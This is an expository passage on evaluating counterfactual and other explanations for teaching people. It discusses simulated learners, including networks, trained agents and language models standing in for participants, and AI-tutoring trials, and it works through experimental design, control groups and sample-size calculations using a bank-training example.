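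*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) uses a student model in place of a human observer. A reward function scores an AI agent's behaviour during training. Developers often have a program learn this function from human behaviour or feedback, and the learned function may reward the wrong things. Each explanation pairs a stretch of the agent's behaviour, called a trajectory, with an alternative from the same starting point, and gives the average reward for both. For example, if a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, an observer might infer that the function penalises swerving.

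The test used a simulated burning building in which an agent rescues people. A small neural network stood in for the human learner and received 46 facts about each trajectory, such as the average distance from an object. It trained on 800 pairs, then predicted rewards for new ones. It did best when a search program had chosen the alternatives to score well on six quality measures, and much worse when the alternatives were random. Even so, the correlation between its predictions and the function's actual rewards never exceeded 0.60, which leaves at least 64% of the variation unexplained.

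Wehner and colleagues also generated explanations with 30 different sets of weights on the quality measures, to test which measures were associated with better learning. More weight on validity (here, a large difference in reward) helped the network most, while more weight on sparsity (here, short trajectories) made little difference or hurt learning. They warn against applying these results to people, because a network can take in many features at once while a person can reason about only a few. They also state that the experiments do not prove that the explanations inform humans.

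Counterfactuals can also correct a model. Image classifiers sometimes rely on misleading cues, much as the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioner's body language. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) studied a classifier meant to distinguish two stages of egg follicle in images of rat ovaries. The classifier should use the arrangement of cells around the egg, but later follicles also tend to be larger, and size alone would give the right answer for 82% of the 1,507 images.

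Their method works as follows:

1. A program changes an image until the classifier gives the other answer.
2. A teacher, who can be a person or another model, compares the two images and decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If only the misleading cue has changed, the new image keeps its original label. For example, an early follicle that the program has merely enlarged is still an early follicle.
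4. The classifier trains again with the new images included, and the process can repeat.

The researchers measured accuracy separately for images in which the cue was correct and images in which it was misleading, then averaged over the groups. Judging follicles by size alone would score 50% on this measure.

| Task | Misleading cue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% |
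| Smiling or serious | A copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells or none | Differences between hospitals | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of follicle | Size | 65.9% | 83.9% |

These gains are direct evidence that counterfactuals can serve one of their purposes, which is to improve a model. The gains depended on both the program that made the images and the teacher. With three other programs, the classifier for cancer cells did not improve. When Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that answered at random, the classifier for squares fell to the level of guessing. Most of the experiments used another model as the teacher, but a human teacher also worked in the experiment with squares.

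In this method a person may teach the model, so the model's gains don't measure what the person learns. Even when the model is meant to represent a human learner, an improvement shows only that the examples contain information a network can use. A network goes through its training images many times and receives the exact value of every pixel, so it could learn from a faint pattern that no person would notice, such as an adversarial perturbation. A failure would be just as hard to interpret, because people have knowledge that the network lacks. For example, someone who already knows what hair is doesn't need hundreds of examples to see that a man can be blond.

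### Agents that see what the user would see

Chen and colleagues train a separate model, called an agent, to do the task that a user would do. The researcher chooses a question, such as whether a model's training data contain a certain error, and works out the correct answer for many cases. The agent trains on exactly the information a participant would receive, including the explanation, and then answers questions about new cases. By training one agent for each kind of explanation, a researcher can see which kinds contain enough information for the task.

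Unlike the students in Pruthi and colleagues' work, these agents still have explanations during the test. This setup suits the study of decisions made with an explanation in view, but it doesn't suit tests of learning, and the explanations can give away the answers. In one task, agents predicted a model's output, and those with LIME explanations reached 100% accuracy, perhaps because the explanation largely reveals the output.

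For that task, Chen and colleagues compared their agents with the participants in Hase and Bansal's study. Both groups did best with LIME, next best with a rule-based method called Anchors, and worst without explanations. The participants scored 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7% respectively, with margins of error of 7 to 9 points. The simulation did not include Decision Boundary, the counterfactual method Hase and Bansal tested.

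Chen and colleagues ran new experiments with people for two other tasks. In one, participants saw a model's output and predicted whether it would rise if a certain feature increased. The researchers call this task "counterfactual reasoning", although none of the explanations was a counterfactual. In the other, participants judged whether someone had filled in missing ages in the training data with the average age. Each task had 80 participants, 20 for each kind of explanation. SHAP, like LIME, scores how much each feature contributed to an output. A GAM is a model built so that users can see the effect of each feature separately.

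| Information shown | Effect of a feature: agent | Effect of a feature: people | Faulty data: agent | Faulty data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents correctly identified which explanations would help people most. The best explanation depended on the task, with LIME far ahead on one and far behind on the other.

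Small differences in the agents' performance did not predict people's results. In the task about the effect of a feature, the agents did slightly better with SHAP than with a GAM, and slightly better with a GAM than without explanations. People's averages were in the opposite order, although the differences were not significant. A reader could easily make the mistake of assuming that a positive SHAP score means increasing the feature will raise the output. This mistake does not affect the agents, which learn what the scores mean from labelled examples. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to rely only on large differences, and to use the agents to choose what to test on people.

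Running a simulation before testing people can save a lot of effort. In the task with faulty data, the simulated agents needed to see many cases at once to detect the error, and their accuracy fell when they saw ten or fewer. The researchers therefore showed people charts of 1,000 cases. Without the simulation, they might have recruited 80 people and shown them too few cases for anyone to detect the error.

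### Language models as participants

A trained agent has to learn each task from labelled examples, but a language model can read a study's instructions and answer its questions. Social scientists already use language models in place of people in surveys and experiments, as *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes, and call these simulated participants "silicon samples". In research on explanations, Hong and Roth also have a language model make the predictions, but they do not compare its results with people's.

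In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment by Celar and Byrne, using seven language models in place of people. The original participants saw counterfactual or causal explanations of an app's decisions about whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe. They rated how helpful the explanations were in 16 cases, predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases without explanations, and said how confident they were.

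For each of these three measures, the original study tested the effect of explanation type, the effect of familiarity, and whether one effect depended on the other, which gives nine statistical results. The best two language models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, each reproduced six. Qwen reproduced all three results for predictions but only three of the six for helpfulness and confidence. Its actual scores still differed from people's, especially for the unfamiliar chemicals.

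The results also depended on how the researchers ran the simulation. Averaging several runs brought the language models closer to the human results in 11 of 14 comparisons and left the other three unchanged. Letting the models see their earlier answers generally helped too. Without human results for comparison, a researcher can't tell which of these choices is right. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge that the original study may have been in the models' training data, and that it is hard to generalize from one study with two similar kinds of explanation.

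In 2026, Kenny and colleagues ran a broader test with 14 language models and adapted versions of five human studies. Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Purpose | What the correlation compares | Average over 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Model and human rankings of three conditions | 0.71 |
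| Relying on advice appropriately | Model and human rankings of three conditions | 0.67 |
| Interest in a recommended film | Model and human rankings of six conditions | 0.76 |
| Improving a model | Model and human rankings of three conditions | 0.57 |
| Reversing a decision | Smaller changes and the model's willingness to make them | 0.51 |
| Overall | | 0.65 |

The figure for reversing a decision shows that language models said they were more willing to carry out plans that required smaller changes. It does not measure agreement with people. Kenny and colleagues treat the result as a match because, by their account, Tominaga and colleagues found a moderate relationship of this kind in people. The Penn State team reported no such correlation in the same study, but the two accounts may refer to different ratings, because the study asked separately about accepting the refusal and being willing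 to act. Without the figure for reversing a decision, the overall average would be 0.68.

To test reliance on advice, the researchers adapted two tasks, identifying professions from short biographies and predicting incomes. The main result covers only incomes, because the language models identified professions so well on their own that advice and explanations could not help much.

### When a ranking can survive wrong scores

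A language model may score much higher or lower than people and still rank explanations in the same order. Kenny and colleagues write its average score with explanation $\xi$ as the human average plus an error:

$$\mu_M(\xi)=\mu_H(\xi)+\epsilon(\xi)$$

If people do better with explanation $\xi_i$ than with $\xi_j$, the language model is certain to rank them the same way when

$$|\epsilon(\xi_i)-\epsilon(\xi_j)|<|\mu_H(\xi_i)-\mu_H(\xi_j)|$$

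The two errors can be large as long as they are similar. In the blood-alcohol study by Warren, Keane and Byrne, people averaged 63.6% with counterfactuals and 59.0% with plain descriptions, a gap of 4.6 points. Three invented results for a language model illustrate this condition.

| Model's score with counterfactuals | Model's score with descriptions | Errors | Difference between errors | Same order as people? |
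|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.0% | 72.0% | 11.4 and 13.0 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 75.0% | 76.0% | 11.4 and 17.0 | 5.6 | No |
| 85.0% | 70.0% | 21.4 and 11.0 | 10.4 | Yes |

In the last row, the errors differ by more than 4.6 points, but the order stays the same because the larger error favours counterfactuals. The condition is therefore sufficient to preserve the order, but not necessary. A researcher would still overestimate the benefit, seeing a 15-point advantage for counterfactuals when the advantage among people was less than 5 points.

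The condition explains how a ranking can stay the same, but a researcher can't use it to check a new simulation because it requires the human averages the simulation was meant to replace. The human gap in the blood-alcohol study also has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the true gap could be as small as 1.2 points, and a difference of 1.6 between the errors could then reverse the order. Causal explanations, at 61.4%, were only 2.2 points below counterfactuals and 2.4 above descriptions.

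Kenny and colleagues found some evidence that small differences between conditions are a problem in practice. They took 26 pairs of conditions from four of the human studies and counted how many language models ranked each pair in the same order as the human results. More models agreed when the difference in the human results was larger (a rank correlation of 0.54). This correlation is only a rough guide because the pairs overlap and 14 of them come from the film study.

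### What the teaching result means

Three conditions can be ordered in only six ways, so a random order would match the human one exactly one time in six and correlate positively with it half of the time. A correlation of 1 from a single language model is therefore weak evidence. In the teaching test, eight of the 14 language models matched the human order exactly and 13 correlated positively with it. Chance alone is a poor explanation for this result, because eight or more exact matches would occur less than once in a thousand tries if the models were independent and ranked the conditions at random.

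But the language models were not independent. They probably learned from much of the same text, and they all received the same examples and questions. Anything in the materials that favoured counterfactuals could have influenced them all the same way.

Because language models may already know the formula for blood alcohol, Kenny and colleagues invented a rule with five unnamed features. All conditions included the same five examples with their correct answers. The counterfactual condition added a changed version of each example, also with its correct answer, so it had ten labelled examples instead of five. The language models may have done better in that condition because of the extra examples rather than the contrast within each pair. Adding a condition with ten ordinary examples would distinguish these possibilities, much as the experiment with the two crescents did by giving both students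 20 points.

The people and the language models also did quite different tasks. The people judged new cases on a familiar subject, drinking, with no explanations in view. The models answered 300 questions about meaningless variables, with the examples and explanations still in the prompt, so their task was closer to an open-book test than to a test of learning. Nobody has reported giving the models' task to people, which would allow a direct comparison.

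The human ranking is also uncertain, because only the difference between counterfactuals and descriptions was significant. The three orders that correlate positively with the human one are exactly those that put counterfactuals above descriptions. The finding that 13 of 14 language models, like people, did better with counterfactuals than without explanations is therefore well supported, but also matching the human position of causal explanations adds little. The published range for the average teaching correlation, 0.57 to 0.82, leaves out the uncertainty in the human ranking, so it is too narrow.

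Collecting more answers from language models doesn't solve this problem. Kenny and colleagues estimate that with 100 answers or runs per condition, a language model reproduces about 93% of the pairwise orders it gives with all its data, and with 300, about 97%. These figures measure how quickly the model's ranking settles, not whether people would agree with it. Capable models can also produce wrong rankings. In the test on improving a model, the two newest Claude models had correlations of −0.5 with the human order, while the older and smaller GPT-4o mini matched it exactly.

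Kenny and colleagues recommend using several families of language models and several wordings of each prompt, then testing the most promising explanations on people, so the method does not replace human tests. They expect it to work best for explanations of clearly different kinds. It is less suited to choosing between two similar counterfactual methods, because the difference in people's results may be small and the language models' errors could easily exceed it.

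## What a teaching or tutoring evaluation needs to measure

Simulated learners can shorten a list of candidate explanations, but somebody eventually has to teach people with the ones that remain and find out what they learned. Suppose a bank wants to know whether counterfactual explanations help trainee loan officers recognise applicants who will repay. The bank has records of several thousand small loans that it made without using its model, so it knows who repaid. The model predicts repayment fairly well but wrongly refuses many self-employed applicants. A complete experiment would have six steps:

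1. Every trainee judges 40 past applications without help. This is the pre-test.
2. A computer assigns each trainee at random to one kind of feedback.
3. All the trainees spend the same 30 minutes on new applications, with their group's feedback after each answer.
4. They judge 40 unfamiliar applications with no feedback, model or explanations in view. This is the post-test.
5. They judge 20 applications that differ from the lesson in some planned way, to test transfer.
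6. Two weeks later, they take another unaided test with new applications.

### What each step rules out

Without a pre-test, the bank could mistake a group that started out better for one that learned more, which is a possible reading of the early lead in the blood-alcohol study. The learning gain of trainee $i$ is the difference between the two unaided scores, and the effect of the explanations is the difference between the average gains of two groups:

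$$G_i=\text{post}_i-\text{pre}_i,\qquad \text{Effect}=\bar G_{\text{counterfactual}}-\bar G_{\text{control}}$$

If the counterfactual group rises from 58% to 72% and the control group from 61% to 70%, the gains are 14 and 9 points. The effect is the difference between those gains, 5 points, although the groups finish only 2 points apart. An easier post-test would raise both gains equally, so subtracting the control group's gain removes that error, along with what people learn from practice alone.

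Gains are harder to compare when some people start near the top, because a trainee who scores 90% at first can gain no more than 10 points. Some researchers therefore divide the gain by the room left for improvement, but this exaggerates small drops in score. Someone who falls from 95% to 90% gets −100% on this measure. It is safer to make the tests hard enough that few people start near the top.

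Without random assignment, keen trainees may choose the explanations and then do well because they are keen. Equal study time matters because counterfactuals take time to read, and people may learn from the extra minutes. *What's Old Is New* (2026) compares small-group tutorials with a standard university course in probability, where control students could attend an optional weekly 50-minute problem session. Those who stayed away spent less time on the subject, which could explain part of any advantage of the tutorials.

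The bank can give all trainees the same amount of time or the same number of applications, but usually not both. If the time is equal, trainees who read explanations see fewer applications, and the bank can compare how much each kind of feedback teaches per hour. Keeping the number of applications equal lets it compare how much each kind teaches per application. A training department probably cares more about how much trainees learn per hour.

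The transfer test shows whether trainees have learned how lending works or only what the lesson's applicants looked like. It could use applicants from a region with lower incomes, or change one detail in a familiar application and ask trainees whether the answer changes. The second format resembles a counterfactual explanation, so it may favour trainees who have just seen dozens of them. The test should therefore include other formats too.

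### Practice with help and performance without it

Researchers are most tempted to leave out the unaided post-test, because results during practice are easier to collect. Trials of AI tutors show how misleading practice results can be. They tested chatbots and practice software, not counterfactual explanations, but the same measurement problem applies.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) divided nearly a thousand high-school students into three groups for mathematics practice. One group used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, one used a version with instructions designed to protect learning, and one had no AI. Practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the protected one. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower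 than those who had no AI. The safeguards largely prevented this harm, but according to a later trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues, they did not raise learning above that of students without AI. A school that looked only at practice grades would have ranked both chatbots above no chatbot.

A counterfactual can help in the same temporary way. In the Alien Zoo, for example, players could copy the better diets they were shown.

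Success without help can also be short-lived. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee practised mathematics on a platform called NUMI. Some had to answer three questions in a row correctly before they could move on. Among students without AI, this rule raised the share who reached three in a row by 28.7 percentage points in the first exercise. A week later, the rule had no detectable effect on their test results. Some students may have reached the streak by luck or repetition, while others may have understood the material and then forgotten it. Without a delayed test, the researchers would have reported a large success, although such a test can't separate these explanations.

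### Five control groups

A difference in results between trainees who see counterfactuals and trainees who see no explanation could have many causes. Suppose a trainee wrongly accepts an applicant who failed to repay. Her income was 40 and her debt was 10, in thousands, written (40, 10). The model would have accepted her at (50, 10). Every group of trainees learns whether each answer was right, and most groups also see something else.

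| Group | What the trainee also sees | What a lead for counterfactuals over this group would show |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | Nothing | The added material helps |
| Ordinary contrasting example | A past applicant who repaid, (70, 5) | A small, matched change teaches more than just another example |
| Mismatched counterfactual | (60, 20), which the program computed for somebody else | The counterfactual has to fit the case |
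| Another explanation type | "Income counted most, then debt" | Counterfactuals teach more than this simpler format |
| Expert's hint | "Check whether her income covers the repayments" | The program teaches more than an experienced officer's advice |

The most common weakness in the evidence is that a counterfactual also gives the learner an extra case with its answer, as in the language-model test by Kenny and colleagues. The contrasting example addresses this weakness.

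For the mismatched group, the program can shuffle the counterfactuals so that both groups see the same changed applications over the whole lesson, but attached to different cases. This keeps the amount of reading and the look of the material the same. However, a trainee who tries to make sense of a wrong pairing may learn a wrong rule. In one bird experiment, randomly placed highlights seemed to do worse than no guidance. The bank should therefore compare both groups with the trainees who learn only whether they were right. If trainees who see correct counterfactuals do better than the mismatched group but no better than those who get only this simple feedback, the mismatched counterfactuals probably did harm.

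An expert's hint is the most demanding comparison and the most useful to a teacher, who could write hints instead of buying software. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* provides a model, comparing ChatGPT's hints, human tutors' hints and no help in four areas of mathematics, with 274 participants. The gain was 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% without help, and only ChatGPT's hints produced a statistically significant gain compared with no help. But ChatGPT's hints did not differ significantly from the human ones, so the study does not establish that ChatGPT taught better than people. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two are equivalent either, despite the title. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out a larger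 one.

*StudentBench* (2026) used a similar design to study preparation for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. It randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Students with an AI tutor did not know which model they had, so a model's reputation could not affect how hard they worked.

### Learning the truth and learning the model

Trainees who study the model's counterfactuals may also learn its mistake about self-employed applicants. The bank therefore needs to measure both the share of their answers that match what really happened and the share that match the model's predictions.

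When there are only two possible answers, the scores can differ only on cases that the model gets wrong. Let $w$ be the share of such cases in the test, $a$ the trainee's accuracy on the other cases, and $b$ the share of the model's mistakes that the trainee repeats. Then

$$\text{Truth}=(1-w)\,a+w\,(1-b),\qquad \text{Agreement with the model}=(1-w)\,a+w\,b$$

Suppose Ana has $a=0.9$ and $b=0.9$, so she has learned to imitate the model, mistakes included. Ben has $a=0.8$ and $b=0.3$.

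| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, model wrong in 10% of test cases | 82% | 79% |
| Agreement with the model, same test | 90% | 75% |
| Truth, model wrong in 50% of test cases | 50% | 75% |
| Agreement with the model, same test | 90% | 55% |

Ana looks better than Ben on an ordinary test with few model errors, but a test balanced between right and wrong predictions shows what she has learned. Both results are accurate, because if the model is wrong about one real applicant in ten, Ana will make slightly more correct decisions than Ben while refusing nearly all the good customers the model refuses. The bank should include plenty of the model's errors in the test, report accuracy separately for cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong, and then calculate the result for the real mix of applicants.

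The same cases may be hard for both people and models, so a high value of $b$ does not by itself show that explanations taught anyone a mistake. It also needs to be compared with the value in the control group. If trainees given simple feedback repeat 50% of the model's mistakes and trainees given counterfactuals repeat 70%, the counterfactuals account for the extra 20 points.

The bank also has to decide whether to keep the model's errors in the lesson. Since it knows who repaid, it can remove them and test whether the remaining counterfactuals teach lending. Or it can leave them in at their normal rate, which shows what would happen if trainees learned from the model when nobody had checked its answers.

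People can agree closely with a model while understanding nothing about the subject. Pinto and Paquette's *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* describes a questionnaire about a model that detects students who are "gaming" a mathematics program instead of working through it. Participants see a grid of features labelled v01 to v24 and a set of patterns, and predict whether the model would flag the student. Pinto and Paquette warn that if the model is simple enough, people may succeed without knowing what the features mean or what the model is for. The task would fairly test whether they can predict the model, but a teacher who passed it might still be unable to recognise gaming in a classroom.

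### What changes when the explanation comes from a tutor

Unlike a fixed lesson, a tutor responds to a learner's particular mistake, so an evaluation of a tutor should record what each learner misunderstood. The simple rule used earlier requires an income of at least 50 and a debt of at most 20. A trainee who believes that only income matters will accept (60, 30) and (70, 40), although both have too much debt. If the pre-test includes several such cases, the bank can identify the trainees who hold this belief. The counterfactual (60, 30) → (60, 20) corrects their belief, but (40, 10) → (50, 10) seems to confirm it.

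A successful correction can barely change the average score. If one trainee in five holds the belief and it lowers each of their scores by 20 points, correcting it in all of them raises the group's average by only 4 points. The bank should report how often that error occurs before and after the lesson, as well as the overall gain.

An evaluation should also record whether feedback changes the learner's next attempt. NUMI's AI tutor guided students through the steps after a mistake without simply giving the answer. Among students who had to get three questions right in a row, those with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer, but took 2.88 minutes longer to reach it. Oreopoulos and colleagues treat these figures as evidence of how the tutor works rather than of how much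 it teaches, because the figures cover only students who made mistakes, and the tutor affected which students made them.

The difference was smaller on the delayed test. A week later, 40.2% of the students with AI and 37.0% of those without it correctly answered a question on the first exercise they had practised ($p=0.065$). On a matching question from a topic they had not practised, the groups scored about the same. Including such a question is an easy and useful check, because if the AI group had also been ahead on it, the likely explanation would have been abler or more willing students, not the lesson. The bank could do the same by leaving one kind of loan out of the training and including it in the tests.

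An evaluation should measure time as an outcome as well as control for it. NUMI's students with AI reached fewer of the later questions in the class period, so a tutor that explains the first topic well may not get to the second. If the bank lets trainees work at their own pace, it should report both how long they took and how much they learned.

Effects may also depend on what people already know. In Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers in Sierra Leone used an AI tutor in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. An outside company wrote and ran the tests, so the tool's makers could not favour it. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, and the effect was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation higher a student started. If the relationship is linear, a student who started one standard deviation above average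 gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and one who started equally far below gained only about 0.06. Counterfactuals could instead help beginners more, since an experienced officer learns nothing from a threshold she already knows.

### Access is not use

Assigning people to a tutor doesn't ensure that they learn from it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that gains from Khan Academy practice with the AI tutor Khanmigo were similar to those from the same practice without AI. Although 96% of students tried the tutor at least once, the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The result is more informative about how to get students to ask for help than about the quality of the help.

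*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a harder case, a trial with 2,379 students at the University of Maryland whose 30 instructors either did or did not receive an AI tutor for their courses. Access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in comparisons between sections of the same course, and by 0.29 across all courses, though the second estimate was less certain. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor, and that at the end of the term only two instructors had it set to guide students instead of answering directly.

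If access harmed only the students who used the tutor, they would have had to lose an average of about 1.9 standard deviations to produce the overall effect (0.29 divided by 0.15), which is hard to believe. Access may have changed how instructors taught, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance in how they taught or graded, which is quite possible with only 30 of them. This problem is visible only because Liu and colleagues carefully measured use of the tutor.

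*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports the opposite result for a different kind of tool. Instructors built tools for their own classes, some of which coached students through practice problems and withheld the final answers. An evaluation therefore has to describe exactly what the learners received, because "AI tutoring" covers both kinds of tool.

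The bank should log which explanations trainees open and for how long, but it should still compare trainees by the group the computer assigned them to. Comparing those who read the explanations with those who skipped them would mostly compare diligent people with less diligent ones.

### How many people the experiment needs

The number of people depends on how much scores vary between participants and on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two groups of equal size,

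$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in each group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $\delta$ is the true difference between the groups. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With a standard deviation of 15 points, $n$ is about $3{,}530/\delta^2$.

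The table uses two differences from earlier experiments: scores were 4.6 points higher with counterfactuals than with plain descriptions in the blood-alcohol study, and 7.7 points higher than with simple feedback among the graduate students in the first bird study. The last column applies if the researchers adjust for pre-test scores and these have a correlation of 0.6 with post-test scores. The adjustment multiplies $n$ by $1-0.6^2=0.64$.

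| True difference | People per group | With adjustment for the pre-test |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 points | 60 | 39 |
| 4.6 points | 167 | 107 |
| 3 points | 393 | 252 |

Testing each person in several conditions, as in the first bird study, makes better use of a small group, but people may carry what they learned from one kind of explanation into the next condition.

These figures are minimums. If the spread is 20 points instead of 15, as it was in some of the butterfly and character lessons, detecting a 4.6-point difference takes 297 people per group. Testing counterfactuals against all five control groups also raises the risk of a false positive. A simple correction lowers the significance level for each comparison to 1%, which increases the group size needed at a 15-point spread from 167 to 249.

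Some participants also drop out before the final test. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports on trials of an AI tutor for science exams that English pupils take at about 16. Of the 929 students who took the pre-test, 644 took the post-test. At that rate, the bank would have to recruit 241 trainees to keep 167. The control group lost 33.2% of its students, and the group with the tutor lost 27.7%. Because of this difference, the trials would understate the tutor's advantage if weaker students were more likely to leave, and overstate it if stronger students were. Researchers can use pre-test scores to check which students left.

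Assigning whole classes instead of individuals makes an estimate much less precise, because classmates share a teacher. The trial in Sierra Leone had 1,763 students in 48 classrooms, and its estimate of 0.258 had a margin of error of about 0.23. If Google and Fab AI had assigned the same number of students individually, the margin would have been roughly 0.09. The bank can assign trainees individually, provided they don't share their explanations with each other.

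Testing whether counterfactuals help some learners more than others requires the largest samples. Suppose the bank wants to know whether they help novices more than experienced staff, and half the trainees are novices. Detecting a 4.6-point difference between the two groups' effects takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of 4.6 points. Most trials can provide only tentative evidence of such differences, and researchers should name the few they intend to test before collecting data.

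### Counterfactuals for student data

Researchers have developed counterfactual methods for education but have often evaluated them by quality scores alone. Pinto and Paquette cite a systematic review of explainable models that predict student performance. The review found no study that evaluated the explanations it produced.

In *The Actionable Explanations for Student Success Prediction Models*, Cavus and Kuzilek trained a model to predict who would pass the last assignment of an Open University course, then generated 369 counterfactuals for the 12 students predicted to fail. Their evaluation involved no students and compared the methods for generating counterfactuals on validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility and the size of the changes. They preferred a method that changed a single feature in each counterfactual.

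Cavus and Kuzilek meant to hold fixed what students can't change, such as age and earlier results. That left six features that could change: the number of credits a student was taking and five counts of clicks on the course website. One method changed 8.69 features on average, so it must have altered some that were meant to stay fixed. Even if a method scored perfectly, a student might flip the prediction by clicking more often on the discussion forum without learning anything. Cavus and Kuzilek conclude that people need to be involved in choosing a method.

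In *KTCF*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) explain models that predict from a student's past answers whether she will get the next question right. Their counterfactuals identify which of her wrong answers would have had to be right for the prediction to change. A program then turns the skills behind those mistakes into a study plan. In one example, a student who struggles to tell leap years from other years gets a plan that covers calendar cycles, remainders and counting multiples.

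In a test on 200 student histories, the best version reached a validity of 0.93, beat two older methods on sparsity and never suggested changing a correct answer to a wrong one. But it changed about 50 of roughly 200 past answers on average, so a student could have a lot to work on even with the method that scored best on sparsity. Kim and colleagues chose counterfactuals partly because earlier studies found that they produce more satisfaction and trust, and they leave a study of learning to future work.

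Such a study would be fairly simple to design. Students who struggle with leap years would spend the same length of time practising the skills in the counterfactual plan, the skills a teacher recommends, or the skills they most often get wrong. They would all later take an unaided test on leap years. The experiment would also test whether practising the skills in the plan helps a student now, since validity measures only whether the model's prediction would change if she had answered differently in the past.

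### Testing the scores themselves

A trial of one method shows whether that method teaches. To test whether an intrinsic score predicts learning, researchers need to vary that score while holding the other scores fixed. The same simple rule about income and debt allows many valid counterfactuals for the applicant (40, 10), so a researcher can choose pairs that differ in one respect.

| Score under test | One group sees | Another group sees | What stays the same |
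|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | (50, 10), distance 10 | (65, 10), distance 25 | One changed feature |
| Sparsity | (55, 10), one change | (50, 15), two changes | Distance of 15 |
| Computational plausibility | (50, 15), common among past applicants | (50, 5), rare among them | Distance of 15, two changes |

All of these counterfactuals are valid. For the first two rows, the researcher would also have to pick applications whose two versions are equally close to past data. Each group studies a lesson of such counterfactuals and takes the same unaided tests. If closer counterfactuals teach better, the group with distance 10 should gain more.

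Two experiments described earlier come close to this design. The 2022 Alien Zoo experiment changed proximity and plausibility together, so it can't show which one mattered. The experiment with shared counterfactuals kept the scores nearly constant and changed how the examples fitted together.

Comparing two levels of a score shows whether the score matters in one task. A developer who wants to use the score instead of user tests also needs to know whether it predicts learning in tasks where nobody has run a trial. Researchers could prepare many sets of explanations with different scores, measure the average learning gain from each set, and fit a formula that predicts gains from scores. They would then have to test the formula on a different subject, such as mushrooms if they had fitted it using loans and birds.

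When testing whether a score predicts learning, the sample size is the number of sets, not learners or answers. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between a score and learning takes about 29 sets, and a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. With ten learners per set, that means 290 or 850 people. The study would probably need more, because if learners' results have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average for ten learners has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and that noise would make even a good score look like a poor predictor.

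### Cost and the staged alternative

The bank's full experiment would need six groups of 167 people, or 1,002 in total. At an hour and a half each, that is about 1,500 hours of participants' time. The result would apply to trainees learning about loans, so a museum that teaches people to recognise butterflies could not rely on it.

Most of this cost is avoidable if researchers don't put every method through the full experiment. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recommend choosing a concrete use first, then moving from cheap, rough evaluations to expensive ones with real users. For teaching, the stages could be as follows:

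1. **Screen.** Compute the scores and discard false explanations where learners need a true statement about the model.
2. **Simulate.** Use trained agents or language models to check whether the material contains enough information to answer the test questions.
3. **Pilot.** Teach 10 or 20 people per group to find confusing wording, tests that are too easy and lessons that take too long.
4. **Run the trial.** Include only the control groups that would change the decision, with a sample size based on the spread in the pilot.

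Researchers should not use a pilot to choose the best method. With ten people per group and a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on a difference is about 13 points, so the best method could easily score lowest. The pilot's estimate of the standard deviation will also be rough, so it is sensible to recruit more people for the main study than that estimate suggests.

A bank that only has to choose between counterfactuals and ordinary examples could run the trial with three groups (counterfactuals, contrasting examples and simple feedback). With adjustment for the pre-test, the trial would need 107 people per group, or 321 in total, before allowing for dropouts. Practitioners ran the science-exam trials themselves, which shows that schools can carry out randomised tests of this size. In those trials, the tutor had an advantage of 0.33 standard deviations over ordinary revision,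 although uneven dropout makes that figure less certain.

The complaint that results are task-specific is partly right, but it also applies to general-purpose scores. Chen and Talwalkar report two experiments with explanations that highlight or score the important features. Professional fraud analysts made no better decisions with three popular methods than with the model's score alone. In a simplified version of matching papers to reviewers, most participants believed that the highlights had helped them, but they made significantly worse decisions than people without highlights. People did better with a method the researchers designed for this task with an expert's help than with the highlights or without them. General-purpose scores could not have revealed this difference, because it depended on what people had to find in the text.

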